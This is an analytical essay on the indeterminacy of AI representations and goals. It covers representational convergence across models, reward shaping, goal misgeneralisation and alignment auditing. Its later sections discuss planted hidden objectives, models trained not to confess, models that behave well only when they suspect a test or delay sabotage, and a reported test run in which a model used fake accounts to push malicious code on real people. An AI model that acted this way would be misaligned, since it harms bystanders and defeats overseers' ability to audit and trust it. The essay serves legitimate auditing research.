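Williams mentions Kolmogorov complexity as a more refined way to measure length. The complexity of x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that produces x. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, there is a constant c such that

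|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant c depends on the length of the program needed to translate between the languages. It hardly matters for very complex targets. But d and d\* differ by little more than the instruction to exchange A and C, and c can easily be larger than that, so the choice of language can reverse the result.

Lewis would choose the language of fundamental physics, but nobody can write out the definition of a railway station in terms of quarks. Schwarz suggests that a measure relative to ordinary English might be good enough. This would be practical but would favour targets for which people already have words. The choice also extends to logic. Sud argues in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that if only predicates have natural meanings, the meaning of "some" is radically indeterminate, and that under a slightly stronger assumption the predicates become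 indeterminate too.

Another candidate is the simplicity of the readout, the function that recovers a target from the activations. A target that a linear probe can predict would count as more natural for the network than one that requires a complicated function. This criterion assumes a choice of coordinates for the activation space and a scale for the target. If we label each station with the square of its distance from A, a linear probe on the same vectors no longer fits exactly. The criterion also can't exclude the rival targets, because a linear probe recovers the carried-over positions, the years or the reversed line as easily as the real positions.

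Usefulness for prediction gives a better reason to reject the shuffled rival. Suppose a passenger has travelled only between B, D and E. The rules "a minute per kilometre" and "a minute per unit of copied distance" fit all those journeys equally well. For the journey from A to B, the first rule predicts one minute and the second predicts two. The train actually takes one minute.

Weatherson distinguishes this kind of naturalness, which concerns what it is reasonable to infer from past cases, from the kind that matters in fundamental physics. Colours, for example, are a good basis for inference although they are not fundamental. Before the passenger travels to A, both rules have been equally accurate, so to prefer kilometres the passenger must already regard some properties as better guides to new cases than others. Weatherson thinks that anyone who learns from experience must rank properties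 in this way, but leaves open whether the ranking reflects how properties cluster in the world or how people happen to generalise.

The measure also depends on what we want to predict. Gaps in years are useless for predicting train times but very good for predicting how much a passenger has aged, so a ranking by general usefulness would put years about as high as kilometres. If we instead ranked them by usefulness for the network's own task, kilometres would rank higher, but then the task would determine the target.

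## Convergence across independently trained models

Definitions, readouts and predictions can rank targets by naturalness only after someone has chosen a language, a set of coordinates or a task. Agreement among networks might avoid this. If many networks, trained separately, end up with the same relations among their states, those relations can't be one researcher's choice or one network's quirk. The argument goes roughly like this:

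1. Networks trained separately, with different designs and data, come to share a structure.
2. The best explanation is that the structure belongs to the world that produced all the data.
3. The relations in the shared structure are therefore natural, not arbitrary.
4. So the networks' states represent the natural targets that have this structure.

The first two steps come from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover what casts them. Ramidi and Scharp separate three claims: that models share more and more structure, that the shared structure is becoming more accurate, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. Huh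 and colleagues don't discuss Lewis's natural classes, so anyone using their hypothesis to decide what a state represents has to add steps 3 and 4.

### Shared neighbours

To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others whose vectors were nearest in the vision model. For its caption, they listed the ten nearest captions in the language model. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of items that appear in both lists:

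overlap = (1/nk) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)|, summed over all i,

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and N(i) and N′(i) are the two lists for item i. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random pairing gives k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 here.

The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that solved more of 19 test tasks were more alike.

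Three explanations have been proposed for why independently trained models converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to learn the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

### Neighbours without distances

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items. We first shift each network's vectors so that their average is zero. We then make a table K of the dot products between one network's vectors, and a table L for the other network, and compute

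CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²), with each sum over all i and j.

CKA lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's vectors doesn't change it. If each vector is a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three networks place eight stations along a line as follows:

| Station | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
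|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| **Network 2** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 24 |
| **Network 3** | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 24 |

Network 2 has the same two clusters as network 1, but no station has the same nearest neighbour in both. With k = 1, the overlap between the two networks is 0, while their CKA is 0.98. Network 3 keeps every nearest neighbour but moves whole pairs of stations to the other end of the line. Its overlap with network 1 is 1, but their CKA is only 0.09.

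Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap because the exact similarity of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable for many purposes, but network 3 would be a poor guide to the railway, so agreement about neighbours is weak evidence that two networks share the structure of the world as a whole.

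### Allowing for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Wider models can score higher because even random vectors have a positive CKA, which grows with the number of units relative to the number of items. Deeper models can score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score.

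They correct for this with a version of the permutation test. They shuffle the captions and repeat the search for the best-matching layers, which gives a threshold t that scores for unrelated inputs rarely exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each score and how capable the language model is. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the rotation that best aligns them.

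| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models also failed to agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They admit that similarity has no true scale, so they can report a lack of evidence for global convergence but can't rule it out.

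Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. They use a formula for the average CKA after random pairing:

√(d₁d₂)/(n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary. For two layers with an effective dimension of 100 and 1,024 items, this is about 0.1. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of 0.01 whatever the layers are like.

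The threshold for the best match follows the largest of these chance levels, even if other layers produced the match. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has 0.50 and 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model now looks less aligned. Shi and colleagues found something like this in three of four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models:

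| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

This seems right, but the evidence for global convergence is thin too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. More worryingly, the trends depend on how researchers prepare the activations. When the researchers clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, the chance-corrected trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, they were −1.00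 and −0.92. So in one family of models, even the local convergence that both sides accept can become divergence if extreme values are not clipped.

### Links without lengths

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the two therefore can't show which difference matters, and adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. The measure is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the station example, each tree joins neighbouring stations on the line. Network 2 shares three of its seven links with network 1, and network 3 shares four.

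Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size even after calibration. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models, using

weight = exp(−|log(d/d′)|/τ),

where d and d′ are the two lengths after rescaling and a smaller τ is stricter. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. At that setting, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained, and with τ = 0.01 both fell below 6%. Some fall is inevitable under a stricter test. It is more telling that the rise with model size also flattened, which supports their view that models converge on relations much more than on distances.

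The claim that this convergence is global is less secure. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. All four links that network 3 shares with network 1 are nearest-neighbour links. In the real models, such links made up about 88% of shared links, so the overlap between trees mostly reflects the overlap between nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

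How local a nearest-neighbour comparison is depends on the number of items. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on much larger sets of pictures if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. In Shi and colleagues' own test, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures are usually much closer than the ten nearest of 256, so the larger test requires finer agreement. The overlap expected by chance also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. When k grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed fairly stable.

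### Shared designs and shared data

If networks do agree on neighbours, the world is only one possible reason. They may also agree because most of them are transformers and companies train them on much the same websites.

Comparing networks before training can show how much of their similarity comes from design rather than learning. Usama and Chang (2026) did this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 and a neighbour overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less similar.

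Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, got a different result for a pair of models with quite different designs, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5:

| Measure, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training made the two models almost completely dissimilar by CKA but several times more similar by neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few very large activations dominate CKA in trained models. The comparison covers only one pair of models and a small set of words, so it can't overturn the result for 14 models. But it suggests that design doesn't explain all neighbour overlap between models.

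Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). If models agreed because they represented the world correctly, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems they solved. Mathematics did show that pattern, with 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a mathematics problem right.

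Networks trained on the same data can also agree on something false. For example, a hundred networks trained on the misprinted guidebooks would all put station C in the same wrong place.

Agreement between a language model and a vision model trained without captions is better evidence for step 2, because the vision model has not been trained on text. A structure that appears in both models probably depends on something that influenced both the photographs and the writing. This could still be a human habit, since people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often want models to resemble people and build them accordingly, which is another human influence.

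Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, defend a more specific version of step 2. They propose that models share a record of which things have which attributes, and that a thing's vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes. Dogs and wolves share many attributes, so their vectors are neighbours in every good model. Each model weights the attributes differently, so the distances differ. This explains rather well why models have the same neighbours but different distances. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models' representations are more similar for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if rare words give noisier estimates. But the same result would follow if models were converging on patterns of word use.

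Step 3 is also in doubt because networks may converge through a shared bias. One of Huh and colleagues' three explanations for convergence is that networks are biased towards simple solutions. If so, two networks might both learn "green" instead of "grue" whether or not green things form an objectively better class. Huh and colleagues reply, in effect, that the laws of nature are probably simple too. That may be true of physics, but it is less obviously true of railways or colour words.

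### From agreement to a target

Agreement between models can still help decide which relations among the vehicles count as structure. A network's function only loosely constrains the distances between its activations, so a match with those distances may be an accident of one training run. A relation that many runs produce is not such an accident. On current evidence, independently trained models agree more on which items are neighbours than on exact distances. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) examines another candidate, the direction of the step from one item to another.

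However, keeping only the robust relations can increase the number of rival pairings. If distances count, the vectors of network 1 fit its eight stations in two ways, because the line is symmetric. If only nearest neighbours count, they fit in 4! × 2⁴ = 384 ways, because we can rearrange the four pairs of stations and swap the two stations in any pair. Discarding relations can never reduce the number of pairings that fit, but the increase might be small in practice, because a thousand items with ten neighbours each would form a much less regular pattern.

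Agreement between networks doesn't help to choose among isomorphic targets, because even a thousand networks that agree perfectly about the five stations fit every isomorphic alternative equally well.

The proof that Huh and colleagues give for convergence relies on this. They imagine a world that consists of a series of events, each with exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to tell whether two pictures come from nearby moments. Under ideal conditions, the dot product of the vectors for pictures a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

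log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If trains at B and C occur together twice as often as chance predicts, for example, the value is log 2. The probabilities are the same for the descriptions, because each description goes with exactly one picture, so a network trained on text ends up with the same table of dot products. But they would also be the same for anything else paired one to one with the events. Huh and colleagues accept that an "event" could be any variable that indexes the observations, "with no further physical meaning". The networks in the proof therefore agree only because what the observations are observations of makes no difference to what they learn.

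A defender can answer that the railway, not the years, caused the networks to agree. This is a good reason to reject the years, but it is a causal reason, and it would be just as good if there were only one network.

A common cause also does not have to be what the states represent. Rain may make a shop's record of umbrella sales and a river gauge rise and fall together, but the shop's record is still about umbrella sales. Miscounting a sale makes the record wrong, while selling an umbrella on a dry day does not. Similarly, a language model and a vision model could agree because both depend on cats, even if the language model's states represent only what people write about cats.

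Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion from the disjunction problem. Alignment measures can show that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but they don't explain why a state produced by both dogs and badly lit horses should represent dogs. They think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also take the results of Gröger and colleagues to show that the worry has practical consequences, since some of the apparent agreement was due to chance. This seems to conflate two problems. Calibration can remove chance agreement, but even if two models agreed perfectly and for good reasons, it would still be unclear whether their states represented dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses".

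Landau and Keren recommend studying what later parts of a network do with its states. Cárdenas Piepereit tried something close to this by translating one model's activations into another model's space and inserting them as the second model wrote. A trial succeeded if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to 19 others. For one pair of models, 23.3% of trials succeeded, compared with none when the activations came from the wrong question. No trials succeeded for the other two pairs. Cárdenas Piepereit describes even the success as a transfer of the vehicle, not of its meaning. The second model could make some use of the vector, but it would have done so whether the vector stood for the things in the question or for the words.

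## Indeterminacy in what a model is said to want

An outcome can fulfil or frustrate a goal, but it can't make the goal inaccurate. In this respect, a goal is like a builder's plan. If the house doesn't match the plan, the builder should change the house, whereas a map that doesn't match the town should itself be corrected. Before companies release language models, auditors try to find out what the models are trying to achieve. If two goals fit the evidence equally well, an auditor who chooses the wrong one may badly mispredict what the model will do.

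A network represents a goal, as I use the term here, if it has internal states that rank outcomes and steer its choices toward the higher-ranked ones. For example, a network that drives trains might score each route and take the one with the highest score. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have desires.

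A model can represent a ranking of actions by value without using it to choose among them, as the title of *Represented but Not Used* (2026) suggests. The paper examines language models that act as agents in a grid and in an online shop. In the grid, a move's value depends on how many steps would remain on the best path to the target. The researchers changed the models' hidden states directly to see whether representations of value influence which action a model selects.

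The ranking also doesn't determine what the scores measure. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the syntactic properties of a goal representation from its semantic ones, as linguists and logicians do with sentences. Route scores of 7 and 5 could measure passengers' comfort or ticket income. The scores alone don't even determine which route is better, because a higher number could mean "better" or "worse". We can tell which from the steering if we assume that the network takes the route it ranks as better.

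### Different rewards, same choices

Two goals are rivals if they would lead to different choices in some possible situation. As with Davidson's temperature scales, a change of units doesn't create a rival. A utility function U gives each outcome a score, and replacing U with aU + b, for any positive a and any b, never changes a choice, even between gambles.

In reinforcement learning, a reward function can change in a less obvious way without affecting the best choices. It assigns a number to each move, and the agent tries to maximise the total, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step it lies in the future. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if we add

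F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Here Φ, called the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number. This is known as potential-based reward shaping.

Suppose a train can go from A to C directly or through B, and the trip ends at C. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C.

| | Original reward | Added | New reward |
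|---|---|---|---|
| **A to B** | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| **B to C** | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −2 |
| **A to C directly** | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| **Total through B** | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | | 7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 5.2 |
| **Total direct** | 5 | | 3 |

The bonus for arriving at B cancels against the penalty for leaving it, and both totals fall by 2, the potential of A. The route through B is therefore still better by 2.2, even though the new rewards make the driver appear to love arriving at B and hate leaving. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from changes of this kind and positive rescaling, no change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless we know more about the environment.

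So a driver who plans perfectly takes the same routes under either reward function, but the two functions value the stations differently. Under the original rewards, the best total is 8 from B and 7.2 from A, while under the new ones it is −2 from B and 5.2 from A. An auditor with a probe for expected reward would find that a driver with the original rewards rates B above A and a driver with the new ones rates A above B, although they always drive the same way.

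A driver who looks only at the next reward would take the direct route under the original rewards, because 5 is more than 0, but would go through B under the new ones, because 7 is more than 3. Whether two reward functions amount to the same goal therefore depends partly on how the system plans.

Observing a perfect planner in only one environment also leaves open many reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. A driver who gets 80 for the trip from B to C, instead of 8, also goes through B. If a toll reduces the reward for going from A to B by 3, the original driver switches to the direct route, because going through B is now worth 4.2 and the direct route is worth 5. The other driver still goes through B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) provides a general framework for such cases and explains why combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce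 the ambiguity.

### Wanting the opposite and planning badly

Observing the system on more tasks doesn't help if we also have to work out how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) for people, whose behaviour reflects biases as well as preferences. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

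Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore rewards and always produce that policy. A more interesting rival reverses everything. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A driver who wants to reach C and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid C but always takes the worst option by their own standards. This holds in every possible environment, so no further observation can distinguish them.

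Preferring the simpler description doesn't help either, because the two pairs differ only by two minus signs and so are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. Combined with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, it fits the person's behaviour perfectly, and its description is hardly longer than that of the policy. A sensible account of a person has to be more complicated, since it might have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity, which counted against the shuffled stations, therefore favours the useless interpretation that people want to do whatever they do.

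Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who interpret one another must share "normative assumptions", which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. One plausible assumption is that a state counts as a desire for an outcome only if it tends to bring that outcome about. This rules out interpreting the driver as someone who wants to avoid C but always goes there.

It is less useful for occasional mistakes. If a train takes the slow branch every Friday, the driver may like the view or may have misread Friday's timetable. With a network as the driver, an experimenter could also correct the journey time it has stored for Friday. If the train then changed route, the misreading would be the better explanation.

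### Goals that coincide in training

Training can also leave open which of two goals a model has if both call for the same actions during training. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game in which a coin lay at the right-hand end of every level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

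The training history seems to support saying that the agent wants the coin. The game's program rewarded the agent for collecting coins, and if the designers had moved the coin during training, the reward would have moved with it. Someone who relies on this history can say that the agent wants the coin but looks for it in the wrong place, while someone who relies on the later behaviour will say that it wants to reach the end. The two descriptions divide the same behaviour differently between a goal and a planner.

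If the agent has an internal state that tracks the coin, it might help to change that state and see whether the route changes. If the route stays the same, the coin has no role in the agent's planning, and it is hard to see why we should say that the agent wants the coin.

Favoring natural goals doesn't help much in deciding what a model wants, because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both ordinary goals. It would count against "get the coin before 2100 and reach the end afterwards". But auditors worry about goals of much the same form, such as "be helpful during tests and do something else afterwards". Such a goal takes longer to describe than plain helpfulness, but that is a weak reason to rule it out if the model can tell when it is in a test.

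Training history is also hard to recover from the finished system. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent trained with a shaping reward can learn exactly as one that has no shaping reward but starts with different value estimates. Under a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. An auditor would need the training records, which outside auditors often don't have. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside auditors often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release.

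### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditing methods by training a language model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether auditors could find it. They taught the model about errors that reward models (the networks that score answers in feedback training) supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams who didn't know about the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Their methods included prompting, analysing the training data and examining features inside the network.

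The model also exploited errors that it had read about but never practised exploiting. This is good evidence against the rival hypothesis that it had only learned a list of separate habits. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis that the model wants to give good answers and believes that whatever reward models like is good.

Asking the model directly is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to a model trained to exploit reward models and to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct model. The ordinary model gave false confessions on four of them, including one that it had a hidden objective. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns its AI auditor that, under the prompt used there, even a model with nothing planted in it will invent a "goal", typically a vague one that changes from one answer to the next. Consistent answers are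 therefore better evidence than a single confession, although a model could repeat the same false story.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half had learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and the researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model, with or without an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator repeated each audit 16 times.

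| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

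The investigator had ten guesses, so it could succeed even if nine were wrong. That is fine for a search meant to produce leads, but success doesn't show that the investigator could identify which guess was right.

The results also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Continuing plain text worked in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but gave only modest gains for models trained on conversations, and those gains largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. This difference may be because a model trained on documents has learned a description of itself that it can repeat. The documents were about PRISM-4, a fictional model that the researchers had trained Llama to play. The state that represents "PRISM-4 flatters its users" may differ from the state that produces the flattery.

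*AuditBench* included five tools that read or changed the models' internal activations. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) got much clearer results from internal features. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for the epicycles of ancient astronomy. For the dessert brand, they found features that responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". Suppressing such features reduced the rate at which the models expressed the planted objective from 100% to 0%, on average across the objectives and models.

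This rules out the possibility that the features had no effect. But they might represent the topic of mousse rather than a goal of selling it, because a model that can't write about mousse can't advertise it either. A test could distinguish the two by offering the model a way to help the brand without mentioning dessert.

Auditors can also report goals that aren't there. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that AI auditors trained with simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Rewarding the better of two investigations worked better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare.

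*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Even with planted behaviours, the researchers know for certain only what they trained the model to do, which the designers of the coin game also knew about their agent.

### A model that suspects a test

If goals that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour in new situations, auditors should test models in as many new situations as they can. This works less well if the model recognises those situations as tests. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study. In that study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,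 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The figure matters for distinguishing a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose the second model misbehaves in half of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspected one, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 100 runs. But if it suspects a test in 96 of the 100, only four runs can expose it, and it has a 1 in 16 chance of behaving well in all four. So 100 good runs provide only about as much evidence as four would from a model that never suspected a test.

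The 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like the second model. It may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or behaved as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to this question. In Anthropic's audits, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

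A model that doesn't suspect a test may still be holding off on sabotage until it has a better opportunity. AISI acknowledges that its methods might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, but it can still fit more than one goal. AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

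The model may have put the task ahead of any harm to bystanders, or it may have been trying to avoid harm and wrongly believed that the bystanders were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. This is evidence against an honest mistake, but it is not conclusive, because the answer to a direct question may not reflect what guided the action. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

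Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were aware of being evaluated. More tests won't settle the disagreement if the models recognise them as tests.

### What an auditor can claim

An auditor can predict how a model will behave over a stated range of situations. If the model behaves well in 300 independent runs sampled from that range, its rate of misbehaviour there is probably below 1%, because a model with a rate of 1% would pass all 300 runs only about 5% of the time. When stating the range, the auditor has to include whether the model suspected a test. If it did in nearly all the runs, the prediction applies to situations where it suspects one, and the runs are little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

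An auditor can sometimes go further and say that a model has one goal and not another. Marks and colleagues could say that their model was exploiting reward models, and not just repeating habits, because they had tested it on errors it hadn't been trained to exploit. Such a claim needs a specific rival goal and a test for which the two goals predict different results. Intervening on the model's internal states can provide that test even when its ordinary behaviour doesn't.

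To claim that a model has a unique goal, an auditor must exclude every other goal that fits the evidence, and none of these methods can do that. Some of the remaining goals don't matter for safety. A shaped reward leaves a perfect planner's choices unchanged, and a model that has the opposite goal but always picks the worst actions for achieving it will behave exactly as the sensible interpretation predicts. The dangerous goals are those that would lead to different behavior in situations nobody has tested. Before anyone moved the coin, an auditor could have reported correctly that the agent reaches the coin when it is at the right-hand end of the level, but saying that the agent wants the coin would have been a guess about levels where the coin is elsewhere.
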